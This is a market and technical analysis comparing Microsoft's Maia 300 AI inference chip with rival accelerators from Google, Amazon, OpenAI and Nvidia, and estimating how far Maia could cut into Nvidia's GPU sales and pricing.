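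AWS describes a complete agent system in which Trainium3 or Trainium4 processes the prompt (prefill), Trainium3SR generates the answer (decode), and Amazon's Graviton5 processor runs the agent's tools. Amazon can make each chip better at its job, but it must decide how many of each to buy before it knows what customers will ask for. Microsoft uses identical chips for prefill and decode, so it can change how many do each in software.

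#### A different way to use four bits

Trainium4 will also store numbers differently. Most of a trained model's weights are near the middle of their range, so a format with 16 evenly spaced values assigns too many values to rare, large numbers. In AWS's tests, such a format used only 78% of its four bits. Placing more values near the middle raised this to 84%.

Amazon's CPTC method encodes up to 256 numbers together and picks the combination of codes that suits the whole group. AWS reports that the method uses 98% of the 4 bits, and that the chip converts the numbers back in hardware with almost no effect on the arithmetic units. Customers could use the gain to get better answers at 4 bits or similar quality at 3 bits.

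The same method shrinks the KV cache 3.54-fold with almost no loss of quality. If AWS started from 16-bit numbers, the compressed cache uses about 4.5 bits per number, slightly more than the 4.25 bits of MXFP4, which Maia 300 supports in an enhanced version. Any advantage for Amazon would therefore come from accuracy, which could be tested by running the same model in both formats.

#### Anthropic and Trainium's other users

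Anthropic runs Claude on more than a million Trainium chips, according to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*. A TechCrunch article that Peake cites lists OpenAI and Apple among the companies Trainium has attracted. Amazon also names smaller users, including the office equipment maker Ricoh and the biotechnology company Metagenomi, and says customers have cut their training costs by up to half. Bedrock, AWS's service for running models, also uses Trainium3.

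Amazon plans to sell Trainium outside its own cloud in late 2027, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans to Make Trainium Available Beyond AWS in Late 2027* (2026). Amazon has not given prices or named buyers. Xie and colleagues, who write for SemiAnalysis, trace the plan to a reorganisation in December 2025 that separated Amazon's chip group from AWS. They see a large opportunity because other chip suppliers charge high markups.

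Amazon still expects to need Nvidia GPUs. Garman said at re:Invent that AWS would install 2 million more over the next two years, Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*.

### OpenAI's Jalapeño, and what Microsoft may do with it

OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño on 24 June 2026. Like Maia 300, it is an inference chip for large language models. OpenAI says it designed the chip around current and future models from the whole industry, not only its own. The manufacturer Celestica helped turn the chip into complete systems, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil AI inference chip for large-scale data centres*.

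Shilov (2026) writes in *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* that the chip is about as large as manufacturing equipment can print in one piece, and that the companies had disclosed few details at the time. Maia 200 is about the same size.

OpenAI's chip took nine months from the start of design to tape-out, when the finished design goes to the factory. OpenAI credits its own AI models with speeding up the work. Broadcom could also bring its years of experience designing chips with Google to the project. Maia 200's developers put their cycle at 18 to 36 months, but they counted until the chips reached data centres, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

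By June, early samples of OpenAI's Jalapeno chip were running AI workloads in the laboratory at their intended speed and power, according to the news agency ANI's *OpenAI, Broadcom Launch Jalapeno AI Chip for LLM Inference* (2026). OpenAI claims the chip does up to 1.9 times as much work per watt as the systems it used for comparison, Insider Monkey reports in *OpenAI Built an Nvidia-Beating Inference Chip in Nine Months*. Microsoft claims 1.4 times for Maia 300, but the two companies may have chosen different GPUs, models and response speeds for their comparisons, and any of these differences could reverse the order.

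OpenAI's plans are several times as large as Microsoft's known plans for Maia 300. In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced they would deploy 10 gigawatts of OpenAI-designed accelerators, starting in the second half of 2026 and finishing by the end of 2029. By comparison, the racks for a million Maia 300s would draw 1.74 gigawatts. The 10 gigawatts cover several generations of chips, of which Jalapeño is the first. In September, OpenAI also disclosed a chip partnership with Samsung, as Ehsan (2026) reported in *OpenAI Picked Broadcom for Its First Custom AI Chip*.

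#### Microsoft's rights to the designs

Microsoft is one of the partners whose data centres will house Jalapeño, so OpenAI's chip may run in the same buildings as Maia 300. Microsoft may also use Jalapeño's design. In November 2025, Satya Nadella told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Microsoft had access to all of OpenAI's work on chips and systems, except for consumer devices. He said Microsoft would first build what OpenAI had designed for OpenAI's own use, and then extend it.

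That gives Microsoft a second option if Maia falls behind. It could order a version of Jalapeño, or use parts of the design, such as a network controller or an arithmetic unit, in a later Maia. Both chips have to run OpenAI's models well, so their designs should have much in common.

The design rights probably came too late to shape Maia 300. With an 18- to 36-month cycle, Microsoft would have settled most of a 2027 chip's design before Nadella spoke. The rights also don't provide wafers, memory or electricity, which are the most likely limits on Maia's rollout. And because a chip contains circuits licensed from suppliers, Microsoft might need its own agreement with Broadcom before it could manufacture them.

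### What outside customers add, and what they cost

Google and Amazon started earlier than Microsoft. Google has had eight generations of chips to correct its mistakes. Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025) write that Amazon has the longest and broadest record of using custom chips in data centres, although it was behind in AI for some time. Both companies use their chips for their own services and rent them to others, while Microsoft's first aim is to run its own products on its chips.

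The most obvious benefit of outside customers is extra volume, but this would save Microsoft little if it reaches a million chips by itself. Spread over a million chips, the $2 billion design cost assumed earlier comes to $2,000 each. Raising production to Google's forecast 8.8 million would cut that to about $230, saving Microsoft around $350 a year per chip, less than 5% of the estimated yearly cost. If Microsoft makes only 100,000 chips, the design cost is $20,000 each, and the extra volume would matter much more.

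Steady demand may be worth more, because a cloud with many kinds of customers can usually find other work for its chips when one service is less busy. Large contracts also help a company reserve memory and factory capacity years ahead, because it knows someone will pay for the chips.

Outside customers also test the software in ways that a company's own engineers don't. Google's researchers mostly use the JAX framework, but most outside developers use PyTorch, so Google has built software that runs PyTorch models on TPUs. Google also supports vLLM and SGLang, two popular open-source programs for serving models. Customers use TPUs for trading research, video generation and self-driving vehicles, and each kind of work can expose faults that a chatbot wouldn't. Anthropic said in 2024 that its engineers go further, writing low-level code for Amazon's Trainium and contributing to Amazon's software.

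The same openness lets outsiders test the chips. SemiAnalysis has tested Trainium3 in its InferenceX benchmark, which has no Maia results. Xie and colleagues report that Trainium3 delivers more performance per dollar than Nvidia's GB300.

In January Microsoft invited developers, start-ups and academics to sign up for a preview of the Maia 200 software development kit, which includes a simulator and a cost calculator. They can use the kit to find missing features and faulty code, but a simulator will reveal less about failures that occur only when thousands of chips run together.

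Selling access also has drawbacks. Customers expect their code to work on the next generation, which makes abrupt changes harder. Microsoft dropped Maia 100's number formats and then changed the memory layout in Maia 300, and its own engineers could adapt to both changes. Customers also need documentation, technical support and protection from one another. The TPU 8tx is an additional system for customers with strict security needs, and Google had to pair it with different host processors.

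Outside users can also take scarce chips that a company's own products need, or compete with those products, as Anthropic does with Google's Gemini. They ask for changes as well, and late requests from OpenAI, the closest Maia has to an outside customer, contributed to the delay of Maia 200.

Microsoft avoids most of these costs by keeping Maia for its own use, and could therefore design a chip specialized for inference. A company that rents out accelerators would find it hard to drop support for training, because many customers want to train and run models on the same hardware. AWS presents Trainium's ability to do both as an advantage. In reinforcement learning, training and inference run side by side, and a customer can move chips from one to the other as needs change.

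### Where Maia 300 leads and where it trails

The 70-billion-weight model from the earlier examples shows what the published figures would mean in practice. All results are for one chip or package at peak speed.

| | Maia 300 | TPU 8i Max | Trainium4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode, 1 user, cache ignored | 510 tokens/s | 490 tokens/s | 700 tokens/s |
| Decode, 100 users with 10,000 tokens each | 9,100 tokens/s | 8,700 tokens/s | 12,300 tokens/s |
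| Applying the weights to a 100,000-token prompt | 1.0 s | 0.7 s | 0.6 s |
| FP4 operations per byte read | 770 | 1,170 | 1,030 |

**Memory.** Maia 300 has more than twice the bandwidth of the TPU 8i and roughly matches the Max. Trainium4 should have 36% more bandwidth than Maia 300. The Max probably leads in capacity, which is useful for agents. A 576-gigabyte package could hold the model and about 55 of the agent caches from the earlier example, compared with 26 on a Maia 300. Reading all of that for one round of tokens would take the Max 33 milliseconds, which is too slow for many live services, but the caches of agents waiting for a tool can stay in memory without being read.

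Maia 300 is slower at arithmetic than both rivals, so processing long prompts will take more chips. But it has the most bandwidth relative to its arithmetic speed.

**Efficiency.** Microsoft claims that Maia 300 has the best HBM bandwidth per watt in the industry, ServerNews reported at launch. To beat Maia 300's 18.9 GB/s per watt, Google's TPU 8i Max would have to use less than about 910 watts, which looks difficult for a package with two large chips. Amazon's Trainium4 would have to use less than about 1,300 watts, which is plausible, so Microsoft's lead may not outlast 2027.

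Trainium3SR appears to give a single user much faster responses than Maia 300, and some customers can already try it. Maia 300 would probably cost less for ordinary conversations because each chip can serve many users at once, but Amazon hasn't published the figures needed to confirm this.

Maia 300's superpod is the largest group of inference chips on one network among those with published figures, although Google's training chip comes close, with 9,600. Microsoft is behind in deployment. AWS added tens of thousands of AI accelerators of all types in a typical week of 2026, while Microsoft would have to install about 19,000 Maia 300s a week to reach a million in a year.

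The ranking also depends on when in 2027 each chip arrives. If Microsoft deploys Maia 300 early in the year, it will compete for several months mainly with Trainium3, Trainium3SR and whichever eighth-generation TPUs Google has released, and it will have the fastest HBM of the group. If Maia 300 is delayed by six months, as Maia 200 was, it will arrive alongside Trainium4, which is faster in both memory and arithmetic, unless Trainium4 is also delayed.

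Cost is the most important comparison for Microsoft and the hardest to make. Google promises up to 80% more inference performance per dollar from the TPU 8i than from Ironwood, and Microsoft claims 30% more from Maia 200 than from the other hardware it was using. Each company measured against its own older equipment, so Google's larger percentage doesn't mean its chip generates tokens more cheaply. Google and Amazon also publish rental prices, but these include a profit margin and are a poor guide to what the companies pay to run their own models.

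## What does Maia 300 change for Nvidia?

When Microsoft announced Maia 300, most of its inference still ran on Nvidia GPUs, according to *微软准备在数据中心大规模部署自研芯片* (Sina Finance, 2026). *Microsoft makes ‘biggest bet yet’ on its own silicon* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Maia chips will take over most of the AI work behind Copilot and Microsoft's other products. Nvidia could then lose orders worth tens of billions of dollars. That would be only about 6% of its expected sales in the chip's first year, and other customers would probably buy many of the GPUs. A general fall in GPU prices could hurt Nvidia more.

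### Nvidia's sales, and Microsoft's part in them

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data centres accounted for $107.6 billion. Nvidia divides its data-centre customers into "hyperscale" companies, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, and everyone else. The latest split comes from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), an automated summary of the company's filing. The previous quarter's split comes from Fortune (2026), and the year-earlier figures are calculated from the growth rates.

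| Data-centre revenue | Aug–Oct 2025 | May–Jul 2026 | Aug–Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale | about $35 billion | $49 billion | $60.1 billion |
| Other customers | about $16 billion | $40 billion | $47.5 billion |
| Hyperscale share | 69% | 55% | 56% |

Nvidia depends less on its largest customers than it did a year ago. Colette Kress, its chief financial officer, said in August that customers outside the hyperscale group would make up roughly half of the data-centre business. But some of those customers are "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out GPUs, and Microsoft is one of their biggest clients. In late 2025 it signed contracts worth about $17 billion with Nebius and almost $10 billion with IREN. If Maia took over enough inference, Microsoft could let such contracts run out, and Nvidia would lose sales to customers that it doesn't count as hyperscale.

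Nvidia does not publish Microsoft's share of its sales, but Microsoft's spending allows a rough estimate. Microsoft spent roughly $34 billion on short-lived equipment from July to September. If half to two-thirds of that went to Nvidia, Microsoft accounted for $17 billion to $23 billion, or 15 to 20%, of Nvidia's revenue in a quarter that covered nearly the same dates.

Custom chips already make up a substantial part of the wider market. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks chip sales, estimated in early 2026 that Nvidia had supplied a little over 60% of the world's AI computing power. Google and Amazon accounted for much of the rest.

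It is harder to tell how much of Nvidia's business is exposed to an inference chip, because the company doesn't report training and inference separately (Blackwood, 2026, *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*). Many customers use the same GPUs for both, so Nvidia may not know the exact split either.

### What a million Maia chips could displace

Nvidia's next financial year, from February 2027 to January 2028, almost matches Maia 300's first year in service. Nvidia had revenue of $81.6 billion and $96.2 billion in the first two quarters of the current year. Adding the latest quarter and the company's forecast of $130 billion for the next one brings the total to about $424 billion. *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (Kerravala, 2026) reports that Nvidia now expects growth of roughly 75% next year, which would bring revenue to about $740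 billion.

The table estimates how much of this Maia could take. It assumes that Microsoft installs a million chips in that year, the number Reuters reported, and that it would otherwise have bought GPUs at $55,600 each, the price used earlier, which includes each GPU's share of the rack. It also assumes that Nvidia receives the full price and that nobody else buys the GPUs. These last two assumptions overstate the loss.

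| Work done by one Maia 300 | GPUs displaced | Lost sales | Share of $740 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a GPU's | 500,000 | $28 billion | 3.8% |
| 75% of a GPU's | 750,000 | $42 billion | 5.6% |
| The same as a GPU's | 1,000,000 | $56 billion | 7.5% |
| 120% of a GPU's | 1,200,000 | $67 billion | 9.0% |

The 75% row fits best with Microsoft's cost claims. In that case Nvidia would grow by about 65% instead of 75%. The lost $42 billion would be about half of what Microsoft seems to spend with Nvidia in a year at its recent rate, so the change would be far more visible in Microsoft's accounts than in Nvidia's. At the same price per GPU, Nvidia's data-centre revenue last quarter was equivalent to 1.9 million GPUs, or about a million every seven weeks.

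If Microsoft is short of electricity rather than computing power, the number of GPU sales Nvidia loses does not depend on Maia's speed. A million Maia 300s would use as much power as about 880,000 GPUs in GB300 racks, so Microsoft could not power those GPUs too, and Nvidia would lose $49 billion in sales. If Maia were faster than expected, Microsoft would get more work done with the same power, but Nvidia's loss would be the same.

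By 2027 Microsoft would mostly be choosing between Maia and Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin GPUs. Each Rubin GPU does more work than a GB300 GPU and probably costs more, so Maia would replace fewer of them but save Microsoft more on each. The total savings may not change much.

Nvidia may have already accounted for some of this loss in its forecast. Large customers discuss their needs with suppliers well before they order. Five weeks after Microsoft announced its plans, Nvidia raised its growth forecast from 70% to 75%, an increase worth about $21 billion. Either Microsoft still intends to buy more GPUs, or Nvidia expects other customers to buy enough to make up for the lost sales.

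### How custom chips could weaken Nvidia

The Straits Times describes Nvidia as having near-total control of the market for training chips, while several companies compete in inference. Inference is growing quickly as businesses adopt AI assistants and agents. If most future spending goes to inference, Nvidia could continue to dominate training and still lose a large part of the overall AI chip market.

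Nvidia would also lose some of its easiest sales. A service such as Copilot needs huge numbers of chips to run a limited set of models, and one company controls the models, the software and the data centres. A chipmaker can therefore sell it tens of thousands of GPUs in a single deal. The same conditions suit a custom chip, because engineers can tune a few models and use the results everywhere.

McCallion describes the result as Nvidia's customers becoming its competitors. Microsoft joined this group late, and its million chips are a small part of the threat. An investment forecast mentioned earlier puts Google's TPU volume at 8.8 million by 2027. If each TPU replaced half a GPU, the same calculation would give $245 billion in displaced sales, almost six times the central estimate for Maia. Nvidia has already absorbed part of that loss, because Google has run its own services on TPUs for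 years.

#### A discount could cost more than lost orders

A buyer with its own chip can ask Nvidia for a lower price even if it keeps buying GPUs. A discount reduces Nvidia's profit more than losing the same revenue to lower volume, because Nvidia avoids the cost of making GPUs it doesn't sell but still pays the full cost of making the ones it discounts.

At a gross margin of 75%, losing $42 billion in sales would cost Nvidia about $31 billion in gross profit. If hyperscale companies keep their current share of its business, they will spend around $385 billion with Nvidia next year, and an 8% discount to them alone would cost it the same amount. Maia could therefore hurt Nvidia as much through lower prices as through lost sales. The price cuts could start before Microsoft has installed many Maia chips, provided Nvidia believes that it will.

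Nvidia's results show little sign of such discounts so far. Its gross margin was 74.8% last quarter, slightly higher than a year earlier. It expects 71 to 72% this quarter, which would mean around $4 billion less gross profit than at last quarter's margin, but costs look like the main reason. Blackwood mentions more complex systems and more expensive memory, and Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy for next year.

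Nvidia's obvious change would be to raise its GPU prices. If customers accept higher prices, Microsoft's chip is not yet giving them much bargaining power. But higher prices would make Maia more worthwhile. If a $55,600 GPU became 10% more expensive, Microsoft would save another $5,560 for every GPU that Maia replaced.

### Why Nvidia may hardly notice

Nvidia loses a sale only if nobody else wants the GPU, and it currently has plenty of other buyers. Its revenue from customers outside the hyperscale group rose by about $7.5 billion in a single quarter. Less than two quarters of growth at that pace would offset a loss of $42 billion over a year, or a little over $10 billion a quarter.

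Some of that demand depends on Nvidia's own money. Shilov puts the company's commitments at $540 billion, with $390 billion promised to suppliers, leaving $150 billion for customers. In 2025, for example, Nvidia agreed to buy any computing capacity that CoreWeave, a neocloud, could not sell to others. Arrangements like this help customers borrow and build, but Nvidia would share the losses if those customers ran out of work for their GPUs.

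Microsoft still needs GPUs for training and for Azure customers who bring their own models. McCallion writes that only some of Microsoft's AI systems are leaving Nvidia's ecosystem. Microsoft could also use any power that Maia saves to run rented GPUs, although it would still need fewer GPUs in total than without its own chip.

Kerravala argues that customers stay with Nvidia because of the systems, software and supply chain it has built around its chips, and that the chip itself was never its advantage. This is convincing for a company that rents a few hundred GPUs and relies on code that others have written, but less so for Copilot, because Microsoft designs its own racks and network and tunes the models itself. For Microsoft, Nvidia's supply chain may matter most of the three.

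Nvidia is also trying to strengthen its position in software. It has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish and download open AI models. Maia runs open models too, and Microsoft will need to adapt them to the chip quickly. If new releases came with code already tuned for Nvidia's GPUs, Microsoft would have more catching up to do.

#### Google and Amazon still buy GPUs

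Google has been replacing GPUs with its own chips the longest, and it is still an Nvidia customer. Blackwood lists Google Cloud among the companies with Vera Rubin racks in operation. Amazon also plans to keep adding Nvidia GPUs alongside its Trainium chips.

These examples show that a company with a successful custom chip still buys GPUs, but they are weaker evidence that Nvidia loses no sales. Google runs Gemini mainly on TPUs and offers GPUs largely because cloud customers ask for them. Without TPUs, it would have had to buy far more GPUs for Gemini. Microsoft may end up with a similar split, running its own products on Maia and renting GPUs to cloud customers. Nvidia would then keep a growing customer but miss out on much of the chip demand from Copilot's growth.

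### What Microsoft has bought since the announcement

Microsoft still buys GPUs. Azure had Vera Rubin racks running by mid-November, and Vera Rubin brought Nvidia $20 billion in its first quarter on sale. Kerravala reports that hyperscale companies put the new racks into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took. Microsoft is paying partly for this speed, which Maia 200's rollout has not matched.

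Satya Nadella said after that launch that Microsoft would keep buying from both Nvidia and AMD. Azure has rented out AMD's MI300X accelerators since 2024, and Microsoft has also used them for its own inference. Maia may be a bigger threat to AMD than to Nvidia. Big customers buy AMD's chips partly as a cheaper alternative to Nvidia's for running models, and Maia can now fill that role inside Microsoft. AMD's chips would still have a place on Azure for customers who want a choice of chips to rent.

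Microsoft must have ordered the GPUs that arrived this autumn long before October, so they are weak evidence of its intentions for 2027. Its orders for the following generation will be better evidence. Nvidia plans to release Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and its next design, Feynman, in 2028. If Maia falls behind schedule, Microsoft can buy these instead, but other companies may have reserved most of the supply by then.

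### How Nvidia and its investors have responded

Nvidia's managers have usually answered questions about custom chips by pointing to performance. Jensen Huang, then chief executive, argued in 2025 that companies cancel many of these projects and that designing a chip makes little sense unless it is better than one they can buy. That November, after reports that Meta might use Google's TPUs, Nvidia wrote on X that it was "a generation ahead of the industry" and still supplied Google.

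Huang's argument leaves out the price. On the earlier cost estimates, a Maia that did only 75% of a GPU's work would still be cheaper, because Microsoft would not be paying Nvidia's profit. A custom chip can therefore be worth making even if it is worse than a GPU. Huang was right about cancelled projects, and Microsoft's abandoned training chip is an example.

Share prices are a poor guide to how investors now judge the threat from Maia, because they also reflect Huang's resignation on 12 November, one month after the Maia announcement, and Nvidia's results five days later. Kerravala writes that the results eased fears about the short term but left open who will decide the company's long-term direction. Kress is interim chief executive.

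Nvidia's plans are set until 2028, so its next leader will mostly influence the chips that come after Feynman. By then Microsoft could have a fourth or fifth generation of Maia, and Nvidia will have to decide how far to specialise its own products for inference to compete with custom chips.

### Nvidia's own inference chip, from Groq

Nvidia has already begun to do this. In December 2025 it agreed to license technology from Groq, a start-up that designed chips only for inference, and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other senior staff. Press reports put the price at about $20 billion. The licence is non-exclusive, and Groq continued as a separate company.

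Groq calls its chip a language processing unit, or LPU. It has no HBM and keeps a model's weights in SRAM, spread over many chips. As with Maia, software plans the movement of data in advance. In March 2026 Nvidia announced the first version under its own name, the Groq 3 LPU, and a rack with 256 of them. Nvidia planned to start shipping the racks in the third quarter.

| | Groq 3 LPU | Maia 300 |
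|---|---|---|
| Main memory | 0.5 GB of SRAM | 288 GB of HBM4 |
| Bandwidth of that memory | 150 TB/s | 18 TB/s |
| Chips in a rack | 256 | 96 |
| Memory in a rack | 128 GB | 27,600 GB |

The LPU's memory is about eight times as fast as Maia 300's but less than a five-hundredth of the size. The 70-billion-weight model from the earlier examples would occupy 70 LPUs. A full rack would have 93 gigabytes left for KV caches, enough for 56 conversations of 10,000 tokens each, while one Maia 300 has room for about 150.

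Nvidia deals with this by using LPUs together with GPUs. A GPU processes the prompt and stores the KV cache in its HBM. For each new token, the GPU runs the attention step in every layer, because that step needs the cache. It then sends the token's list of numbers to the LPUs, which apply most of the layer's weights and return the result. This keeps the weights, which all users share, in the LPUs' fast SRAM and each conversation's separate cache in the cheaper HBM. The two kinds of chip must exchange data in every layer, so even a short delay on the connection adds up.

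Nvidia's combined system, like Amazon's Trainium3SR, is aimed at customers who will pay more for very fast answers. Microsoft's single type of chip is simpler and probably cheaper for Copilot's ordinary requests. But if users come to expect agents that respond several times faster, Maia 300 could be too slow for the market Microsoft designed it for, and Microsoft might have to buy the faster system from Nvidia.

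The purchase also weakens the claim that general-purpose GPUs are enough for all inference, since Nvidia would probably not have spent so much on a specialised design if it believed that. It is unclear how much the technology has earned, because Nvidia reports data-centre revenue by type of customer, not by product.

### The same factories and memory makers

Maia reduces Microsoft's dependence on Nvidia, but not on Nvidia's suppliers. TSMC manufactures both Nvidia's GPUs and Maia's compute chiplets, and Microsoft and Nvidia buy HBM4 from the same three makers. An earthquake or blockade that stopped production in Taiwan would cut off Microsoft's supply of both Maia chips and Nvidia GPUs.

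Nvidia has the stronger position in a shortage. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, and Kress said its supply agreements run to the end of the decade. TSMC's leaders visited Nvidia's offices during the week of the November results. Based on the earlier cost estimates, the memory and compute chiplets for a million Maia 300s would cost Microsoft about $5.3 billion, or 1.4% of Nvidia's commitments.

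Memory supply could therefore determine how many GPUs Maia displaces. If the memory makers can't increase production, every Maia 300 uses HBM4 that could have gone into a Rubin GPU, which needs the same amount. Nvidia has already reserved a lot of supply, so Microsoft is more likely to run short. It would then have to buy more GPUs from Nvidia to get the memory it needs.

Rising memory prices affect both companies, although Nvidia can pass some of the increase on to its customers. If the price of a stack of HBM4 rose from the $600 assumed earlier to $900, each Maia 300 would cost Microsoft $2,400 more, or almost 10%. Microsoft would have to pay that itself or charge more for Copilot.

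Nvidia's $390 billion in commitments also carries a risk. If its gross margin next year is 72%, $740 billion in sales will cost about $207 billion to produce, so the commitments cover nearly two years of production at that level. If custom chips take customers faster than Nvidia expects, it may have to pay for components it can't use or cut prices to sell the finished GPUs. Lower prices would save Microsoft money on GPUs but make Maia harder to justify.

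The Groq chip lets Nvidia partly avoid both bottlenecks, because it needs no HBM and Samsung makes it instead of TSMC. Microsoft has no equivalent, since every Maia 300 needs TSMC's newest process and eight stacks of the scarcest memory.
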